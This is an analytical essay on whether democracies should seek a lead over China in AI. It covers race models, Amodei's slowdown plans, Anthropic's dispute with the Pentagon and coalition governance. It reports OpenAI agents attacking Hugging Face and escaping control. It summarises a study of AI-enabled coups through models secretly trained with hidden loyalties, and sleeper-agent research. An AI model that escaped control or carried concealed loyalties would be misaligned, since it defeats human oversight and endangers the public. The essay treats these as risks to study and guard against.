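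The present lead of about seven months has provoked spying and copying but no military attack, so it is reasonable to expect China to tolerate a modest lead sought for cyber defence. A lead that threatened to disarm China would be harder to keep, because China would have the most reason to attack just before the United States secured it. American leaders could try to hide such a lead, defend it or reassure Beijing about its use, but hiding it would make the reassurance hard to believe. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another.

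### Whether repressive governments are more aggressive abroad

These arguments assume that a Chinese lead would endanger other countries. Critics object that a government can treat its own citizens brutally and still leave its neighbours alone. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Since then the United States has fought in Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Iran, among other places.

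In the best-known research on the subject, the political scientist Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that liberal states almost never fight one another but often fight states that are not liberal. The pattern has held up well statistically. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain it away. Scholars still disagree about why the pattern holds. Some credit elections and shared norms, while others credit trade or the Cold War alliances that put most democracies on the same side.

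This gives democracies a good reason to worry less about one another's AI, and it supports the case for a coalition whose members share chips and models. It doesn't reassure countries outside the coalition. Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change other governments during the Cold War. Some of the targets, such as Chile's government in the early 1970s, had been elected. A Chinese official who read this research would find little reason to think an American lead was safe.

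Autocracies also differ in how often they start military disputes. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that civilian autocracies in which other powerful people could punish or remove the leader were about as restrained as democracies. Military regimes and those dominated by one man started more disputes. For decades after Mao, China was close to the restrained type, but Xi Jinping has since abolished the presidential term limit and removed many rivals.

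The case for fearing China therefore depends more on particular disputes than on its being an autocracy. China has clashed with India on their border, its ships ram Philippine vessels and fire water cannon at them in the South China Sea, and it refuses to rule out force against Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people, as part of China, so it would describe conquering the island as keeping order at home.

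AI could also strengthen the link between repression and aggression. If Weeks is right, some autocracies are cautious abroad because officials and generals can remove the leader. A ruler with an automated army and police would need those people much less, and might then behave more like the one-man regimes that start more disputes. Democracies could also become less cautious. Their voters have often turned against a war because soldiers died, and may tolerate one for longer if most of the losses are machines.

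## Whether seeking a lead makes AI more dangerous

The case for a democratic lead rests on the assumption that whoever builds very powerful AI will be able to control it. If nobody can, it matters little who builds it first, and hurrying to be first leaves less time to learn how to control it.

This is why Tegmark called the entente strategy a delusion. Amodei proposed that the coalition gain its advantage partly by "scaling quickly". Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that this would virtually guarantee that China did the same and that both sides cut corners. He doubts that current safety training would protect them, because most of it teaches models not to say bad things and does little to shape their goals. He also challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He sees no good reason to keep such a plan secret, because a company that lost the race would much rather have a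 rival control its AGI than have nobody control it.

Amodei accepts that people could lose control of AI, but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk is not fixed and that careful developers can make it very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Who develops powerful AI first matters much more if the danger depends mostly on how careful the developer is than if it depends mostly on how hard AI is to control.

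Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", which does specific jobs and which people can control. He would hold back AGI until its makers can show how unlikely it is to fail, as makers of jet engines must. He expects China to adopt similar rules because its government doesn't want to lose control either. But regulators would have to know which systems are tools, and even developers can misjudge whether they control a system. OpenAI, for example, thought it had its agents under control until they attacked Hugging Face in July.

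### Three other arguments against racing

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in "Against racing to AGI" (2025) that racing isn't in the racer's own interest. They say it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed in time. Winning may also bring less than racers expect, since the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

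In "The Manhattan Trap" (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this would give a rival reason to start a war before the project succeeds and give the project's leaders reason to take risks with control of the AI, and that success would give the winning government enough power to undermine its own democracy. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other won't. Inspections could solve that problem, but they could not solve a prisoner's dilemma, where promises to hold back tend to collapse because each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

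Which dilemma the two countries face depends on what their leaders believe. A president who thinks the winner will probably lose control of its AI has nothing to gain by winning. But a president who is confident that American engineers can keep control may still prefer winning to an agreement, which would put the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge and has warned about talk of an AI race since 2018, thinks such talk is partly responsible for the race. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), he argues that the evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence is weak, but that it could start racing because Americans insist it already is. Officials in Beijing who keep hearing that the winner will dominate the world may decide that they had better compete. Beijing's plans still treat AI mainly as a general-purpose technology,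 which supports his view of what China is doing now, but his claim about the effect of American rhetoric is a prediction. Rhetoric about China also can't explain all of the hurry, because American companies would still be racing one another for customers if China built no AI.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster, from zero if it took full precautions to 100% if it took none.

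How much the teams cut corners on safety depends on their enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes enmity as how bad a team considers another team's victory compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks the two are equally bad, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams, A and B, know each other's capability, and A is seven months ahead. Full precautions would take 24 months, and taking half of them would remove half the risk. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. Their enmity is 0.5, so each values the other's safe victory at 0.5.

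1. A plans to spend 17 months on precautions, which gives it a 71% chance of avoiding disaster.
2. B can win by spending just under 10 months. It would then have about a 42% chance of a safe victory, worth 0.42 to it. If it lets A win, it gets half of 71%, or 0.35. So B cuts corners.
3. A sees this coming and spends less. At 14 months, B gets 0.29 whether it undercuts A or not, so it has no reason to.
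4. A wins with 14 months of precautions, and the chance of disaster is 42%.

If the enmity were 1, B would gain nothing from A's victory and would drop all precautions if that let it win. A could then spend only its seven-month lead on precautions, and the chance of disaster would be 71%. In general, the time the leader can spend on precautions is its lead divided by the enmity, up to the time full precautions take.

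| A's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 7 months | 71% | 42% |
| 12 months | 50% | 0% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows how long full precautions would take or whether they exist. But the model supports both Anthropic's claim that a longer lead gives the leader more room for safety and its critics' claim that hostility reduces that room. In the model, halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. The entente strategy includes both an offer to share the benefits of AI, which should lower enmity, and a bid for military superiority, which should raise it.

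Adding more teams can increase the chance of disaster. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 24-month range, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. At full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 67% with three and 75% with four, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

Knowing a rival's capability can also increase the danger. If those two teams knew each other's, the average chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%. A team with a long lead would be more careful, but close races are more common than long leads, and in a close race the teams would cut nearly all their precautions.

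Armstrong and his co-authors assumed a single race without agreements, so their result doesn't mean that secrecy is safer in general. If teams can agree to slow down, each needs to see that the other is doing so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

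All these models assume that teams calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a simplified race made less safe choices. If governments behave similarly, holding China back could make its developers more reckless, which matters because an AI built by the second-place developer can also escape control. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers found the pattern by exploring their data and hadn't predicted it, the race was short, and participants risked only their own payoffs.

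### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of a lead reply that a country without one cannot slow down. Amodei has said the most about how he would use a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He thinks an "extra year or two" could now greatly reduce the danger, whereas a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

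He proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. But he thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because after that, in words Qian quotes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

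On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wants a general rule of waiting 60 to 90 days.

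The share of the lead that each delay would use up, if China kept going at full speed, is simple to work out:

| Delay | Share of a 12-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 8% |
| Six weeks | 12% | 23% |
| 60 days | 16% | 33% |
| 90 days | 25% | 49% |
| One year | 100% | 200% |
| Two years | 200% | 400% |

The waiting periods would slow research less than the table suggests, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. But each new frontier model would bring another waiting period, so the delays would add up.

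Six weeks clearly fits within the lead. A year would use up all of the longer lead, and two years would exceed it. Even the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 is only about as long as the extra time Amodei wants for safety. A country that used all of that lead for safety work would be level with China at the end, so the same months couldn't also provide a military advantage.

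A national lead may also give a company little room for safety, because in the race model that room depends on the leader's distance from its nearest rival. Anthropic's nearest rival is another American company, and Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 12-month lead over China would do little to let Anthropic slow down if OpenAI were two months behind it. Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to coordinate, which he says would need the government's help. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that competitors would need an exemption from antitrust law before they could discuss coordinating.

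Anthropic wants to lead so that others copy its safety practices, but Amodei, who runs the company, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. After studying Anthropic's internal data, METR's evaluators estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

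Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share-sale prospectus. The article concedes that a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic also says the time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. The company went public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, so investors evidently didn't think caution would cost them much.

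### Whether China would slow down too

The table above assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and stop for a year while Chinese companies continue at full speed. China catches up after seven months and is five months ahead by the end of the year. If the Americans work at half speed instead, China catches up after 14 months. By then the Americans have done seven months' worth of work, so they have gained seven extra months for safety, the same length as their lead. A gentler slowdown spreads the extra time over a longer period but doesn't add to it.

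Now suppose China advances only by copying American models, and takes seven months to copy each one. If American companies work at half speed, China still gets each advance seven months late. If they stop, China catches up after seven months, but it can't overtake them however long the pause lasts, because it has nothing left to copy.

China does some of each. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories save effort by following closely behind American ones. They distill American models, use methods that American laboratories have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of about seven.

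These figures give a rough range for how long a complete American pause could last before China moved ahead. In the worse case, China draws level by copying after seven months and then moves ahead at its old speed. In the better case, it draws level but can't move ahead until its own chips and research would have brought it that far without copying, after 13 or 14 months. A one-year pause might therefore be safe if China depends heavily on copying, but a two-year pause would lose the lead in either case. Amodei has his own reasons to expect the better case, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes him saying that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the frontier but not level with it.

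Anthropic also wants to stop the copying, which might extend the lead to about 13 months. But China would then be advancing independently, so the United States could no longer count on it to slow down too, and each month of American delay would shorten the lead by about a month.

ChinaTalk also considers companies that keep building at full speed but hold each model back for another six months of testing. China would then have only older models to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. Longer testing would protect the public from unsafe releases, but it would not prevent accidents inside the laboratories, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested.

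Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory could do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one if their models were equally good. At that rate, the Americans could lose six months of their lead to a slowdown and regain it in about seven months. But they would have to rush, with more dangerous models than they have now, and would give up much of the caution that the slowdown was meant to allow.

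Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development overall, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only whether the United States can do it without losing its lead. His main conclusion would not hold if China got many more chips.

David Sacks took the opposite view while advising Trump. He put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. This is a reasonable argument against a long pause but a weak one against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates have proposed would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. That is one blogger's rough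 estimate, but even if it were several times too low, the rules would still have less effect than Anthropic's six-week delay.

### How large a lead would ever be enough

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none gave her a figure. She thinks their implicit answer is that larger is always better. They keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up, many of which have little to do with the best models. For example, they cite the fact that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But China can't turn the extra power into more AI because it is short of advanced chips. If people treat every Chinese strength as a reason to get further ahead first, they will always have a reason not to slow down.

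Supporters could answer her by stating in advance how long a lead would be enough. If full precautions would take 12 months and enmity is at its highest, the race model implies a lead of 12 months, plus any margin the country wants to keep afterwards. Few people would agree on those numbers, but a government that published its own would at least commit itself to slowing down at some point. Anthropic has named a target lead but hasn't promised to use any particular part of it for precautions.

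### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, states that arm only because they fear one another can all end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis, also a political scientist, argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

AI does badly on the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software helps its owner both to repair its own systems and to break into others', and outsiders can't tell which the owner is doing. AI may also do badly on the first condition, since such a model seems to help attackers sooner than defenders. Jervis's theory therefore predicts that Beijing will see an American lead as a threat even if Washington wants it only for defence. Talk of dominance adds to the problem. Anthropic writes of having built the "tools for AI dominance",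 and Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal in Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto Romero quoted in his newsletter. The accusation is self-serving but has some basis, because Amodei wants tighter limits on chips for China at the same time as safety talks.

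A Chinese state newspaper condemned Amodei's slowdown plan as a weapon against China, but Trump rejected it for the opposite reason. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he said that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that the plan would hurt America's chances of reaching superintelligence first.

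The two governments are nevertheless talking. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that, after Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.

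Some people support going further. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government in July to prepare to coordinate with other countries on the pace of AI research done by AI. The institute recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and develop ways to check compliance. Amodei has suggested limiting how fast AI can improve itself. He compares this limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible.

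The history of SALT suggests that a large lead could make such an agreement harder to reach. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It signed the first SALT agreement in 1972, after roughly catching up in long-range missiles. A country may refuse limits that would keep it behind. This weakens Amodei's argument that a lead gives democracies more bargaining power, although China might accept limits anyway if it feared losing control of AI more than coming second.

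### Weighing one risk against the other

Seeking a lead is worthwhile, on these arguments, if it lowers the risk from autocracies by more than it raises the risk from AI itself. Each risk has to be weighted by how bad the outcome would be:

fall in the chance of autocratic dominance × its harm > rise in the chance of losing control × its harm

Even accurate estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe or lasting authoritarianism wouldn't show whether seeking a lead makes AI more dangerous, because they don't measure how much a race would change either risk. People often compare such estimates anyway. A commenter on Tegmark's essay guessed that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5 to 25%, and the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Infobae reports that a safety lead at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%.

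The figures below are invented to show which disagreements matter. The harm of autocratic dominance is set at 1 throughout.

| Assumption | Fall in chance of dominance | Rise in chance of losing control | Harm of losing control | Benefit against cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead helps a lot and adds a little danger | 10 points | 3 points | 1 | 10 against 3: seek it |
| The same, but losing control is five times as bad | 10 points | 3 points | 5 | 10 against 15: don't |
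| A lead is seldom decisive | 2 points | 3 points | 1 | 2 against 3: don't |
| Developers can control such AI one time in ten | 1 point | 10 points | 1 | 1 against 10: don't |
| The leader spends enough of its lead on safety | 10 points | Falls by 3 points | 5 | Both risks fall: seek it |

The answer changes from the first row to the second when losing control is a little over three times as bad as autocratic dominance. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction will stay with the first row, while someone who expects dictatorships to end eventually, or who cares a great deal about the people who could live in the future, will move to the second.

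The third row applies to readers who share Fearon's doubts that AI could overcome nuclear weapons. If a Chinese lead wouldn't let China dominate anyone, preventing that lead has much less benefit, and even a small increase in danger outweighs it.

Tegmark's view is close to the fourth row, where the two risks are connected. An autocrat can't dominate the world with an AI he doesn't control. If control succeeds only one time in ten, a lead that would cut the chance of dominance by 10 percentage points if control were certain cuts it by only one. The lead then has little benefit, even before counting the harm of losing control.

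Amodei's argument depends on the case in the fifth row, where the lead makes AI safer and keeps autocracies behind. That requires the leading companies to stop and do the safety work while a competitor is close behind them. Anthropic has announced a six-week delay, but no American law requires its competitors to match it.

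## Who controls AI that is built in a democracy

American companies currently lead in AI, and no federal law specifies what they or the government must do with that lead. Supporters of developing AI in democracies expect it to serve the public because voters can replace a bad government and courts can restrain it. But democracies also rely on soldiers and officials to refuse unlawful orders, and AI could replace those people in the United States as well as in China.

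### How a few people could take over

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It describes three dangers:

- AI that obeys one person. Suppose an army that fears falling behind a rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't settle which comes first when the two conflict. In some of those conflicts, the robots will carry out an illegal order.
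- AI with a hidden loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, until an army bought some of them.
- Exclusive access. Executives or officials could keep the best model to themselves, on grounds of security, and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the army's drones. They might not need most of the armed forces. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

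All three need AI far more capable than today's, and the first two also need governments and armies to hand important work over to it. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until the right moment, but a loyalty that passes undetected through several generations of models would be much harder to create.

A longer lead over China in AI would make a coup in the United States more dangerous for the rest of the world. If the lead were decisive, whoever took over the American government could dominate other countries. People who expect a decisive lead, as Aschenbrenner did, therefore have the most reason to ask who would control that lead.

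Davidson and his co-authors want companies to check their models for hidden loyalties and to guard the weights even against their own senior executives. They also say that armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. They want governments to avoid a single central AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to end up with such a project, partly because centralizing the work could keep out Chinese spies. Centralization would make theft harder, but a plotter would also have fewer people to win over or bypass.

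### Amodei's limits for democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the threats of AI-enabled tyranny in this order: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn against it. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

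He applies the rule to the four tools that worry him in the hands of autocrats. He considers mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda always illegitimate. Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have proper uses in defending democracies, so he would allow them with safeguards. His main fear is that a handful of people with their "fingers on the button" could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

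Existing law doesn't reliably enforce even the first two limits. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but Amodei thinks it would probably not stop the government from recording every public conversation. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out how loyal each citizen is.

In his June essay on policy, Amodei suggested laws to fill such gaps. Courts and legislators would oversee autonomous weapons alongside commanders, and a judge or legal panel might be able to switch them off. The government could never use them inside the country. Its agencies could no longer buy Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies, and anyone facing a government lawsuit or penalty would have a right to AI as capable as the government's.

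Some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The contract gave the company a reason to interpret its limits loosely, but about a month after the January essay appeared, it risked its government business rather than give up two of those limits.

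### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 27 February 2026, after talks broke down, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out.

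That same day, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. He issued the formal decision on 3 March, under two laws. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

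Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law, and got opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law | A military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | For the government, April |
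| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August | For the government, 25 September |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California court called the government's evidence "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the court found the designation to be unlawful retaliation against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's plans. The Constitution protects such criticism.

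The Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the evidence that persuaded the court. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

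The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude once it was in use. But the judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The same is true of almost every company that sells AI to the government. Anthropic differed mainly in that its model had sometimes refused requests and the company had objected to a use, so the ruling gives other suppliers a reason not to object.

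Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, noting that since 2018 the court had overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, contractors who use Claude in work for the department risk breaching their contracts.

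The case confirms part of what supporters say about democracies. Anthropic defied the president, argued its case in open court and won half of it, which no Chinese company could expect to do. But the government needed only one of the two laws to exclude Anthropic. The company has already spent most of a year under the designation, and a smaller firm might have given in.

### The White House Accord

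On 29 September, four days after the Washington ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement.

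Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would face bad publicity, and perhaps a complaint from regulators or investors if it had told them it was complying. An outside audit could still help guard against hidden loyalties, one of the dangers that Davidson and his co-authors describe, if it looked for them.

The companies' promises do not limit the government's use of surveillance or autonomous weapons. The accord also offers little protection against the president, because the president chooses the overseer.

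### Whether companies or governments should set the limits

The government has a serious democratic argument. Nobody elected Amodei, and Anthropic can change its terms of use whenever it likes. Allowing "all lawful purposes" leaves the limits to the law, which elected representatives make. Trump put it more crudely, saying the country would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The Washington court took a similar view in April. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes it weighing a "contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military gets vital technology during a war.

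Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can decline to buy a model it doesn't like, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a supply-risk designation. The officials served under presidents of both parties, although the best known, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, worked for Democrats. They also noted that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic's products are a danger to it.

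"Lawful" is also a weaker standard than it sounds when the law predates the technology. Congress never voted to let the government infer every citizen's opinions from street recordings, and it didn't foresee that anyone could. A company that refuses to help with such a project may be protecting voters' chance to decide on it, which they haven't yet had.

When several companies can supply a comparable model, Anthropic's refusal doesn't stop the government from doing anything, because the government can go to a competitor. The refusal is then easy to defend, but it does little to protect the people under surveillance. If one company were far ahead of the others, its terms of use would work almost like a law, and the government would have a much better case for overriding them. Congress could settle the matter for every supplier by passing its own limits, as Amodei has asked it to.

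### People who have no vote in the matter

In Axios's description, Anthropic's conditions ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and did not mention anyone else. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. An engineered virus or a runaway AI agent could reach them as easily as it could reach Americans, and supporters want military superiority over some of their countries. Whether they live in China or in a democracy such as France or Japan, they cannot vote in American elections or, as Anthropic did, sue the American government for violating its own constitution.

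The coalition Amodei proposed in June is partly meant to give other countries a stake. Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them. They would agree on compatible safety tests, align their rules to approve AI-designed medicines faster, and defend one another with drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. If AI destroyed jobs in many countries at once, they would coordinate economic support. Some of the benefits would go to developing countries.

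To join the coalition, a country would need civil-liberties safeguards like the ones Amodei wants in the United States. He says American law lacks at least one of these, because agencies can still buy people's data in bulk. On a strict reading, the United States, the coalition's most important member, would not yet qualify.

Amodei's list of things to share with allies doesn't include model weights or a vote on how companies use them. The developers, nearly all of them American, would keep the weights, which would remain under American law. Allies would get chips and a say in common standards but would still depend on the US government's goodwill. After seeing how the administration treated an American company that objected to its plans, they may doubt that it would listen to them. The coalition could fail if enough allies decided that membership only made them more dependent.

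### The objection from those left out

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Ryan welcomes Amodei's call for binding safety rules but thinks a closed group of countries can't govern risks that affect everyone. He argues that inspectors need to see what is happening where the danger is, which may well be outside the coalition, and that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped write. He notes that the developing world appears in Amodei's essay only as a recipient of benefits, though weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks leave many of its people especially exposed to biological attacks and hacking. He adds that democracies in particular weaken their own claim to write the rules when they shut others out.

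Ryan would start with a United Nations General Assembly process on how to verify what AI developers are doing. Countries most at risk would help set the standards, and a body with wider membership than any one coalition would have the authority to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. His model is the nuclear age, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspections included rivals as well as friends.

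The nuclear example supports him on inspections more than on fairness. The treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, yet nearly every country has joined. Countries without weapons accepted these unequal terms because the treaty offered them help with nuclear energy, protection against their neighbours getting the bomb, and a promise of eventual disarmament. Amodei's coalition also offers benefits in exchange for restraint. If it let prospective members negotiate the terms, as countries did with the nuclear treaty, it could answer much of Ryan's objection without admitting China at the outset.

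A United Nations body would also give votes to governments, many of which don't represent their people. A Uyghur in Xinjiang has no more say over China's vote at the UN than over American AI policy. Including every state wouldn't make the rules democratic, though it would make them more acceptable to states, which matters for compliance.

### Three other ways to share control

Other proposals would change who builds the models or who decides how fast they advance.

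| Proposal | Who would control the weights | Who would have a say |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-power project | The project's founding members | Mostly the founding members |
| Project including China | A joint body | The United States, China and other members |
| Global citizens' assembly | The companies, as now | A sample of the world's people |

#### A project of middle powers

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that countries with good researchers and some computing power, but not enough to compete alone, build frontier models together. The 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several researchers at the University of Oxford. They think that if these countries instead rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off, copy their data or keep the best versions for itself, and that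 if they go without, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and the work would take place at a few main sites. Precedents include the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The founders would choose whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or publish the weights. Countries that joined later might therefore be in much the same position as Amodei's junior partners, with access to models that others control.

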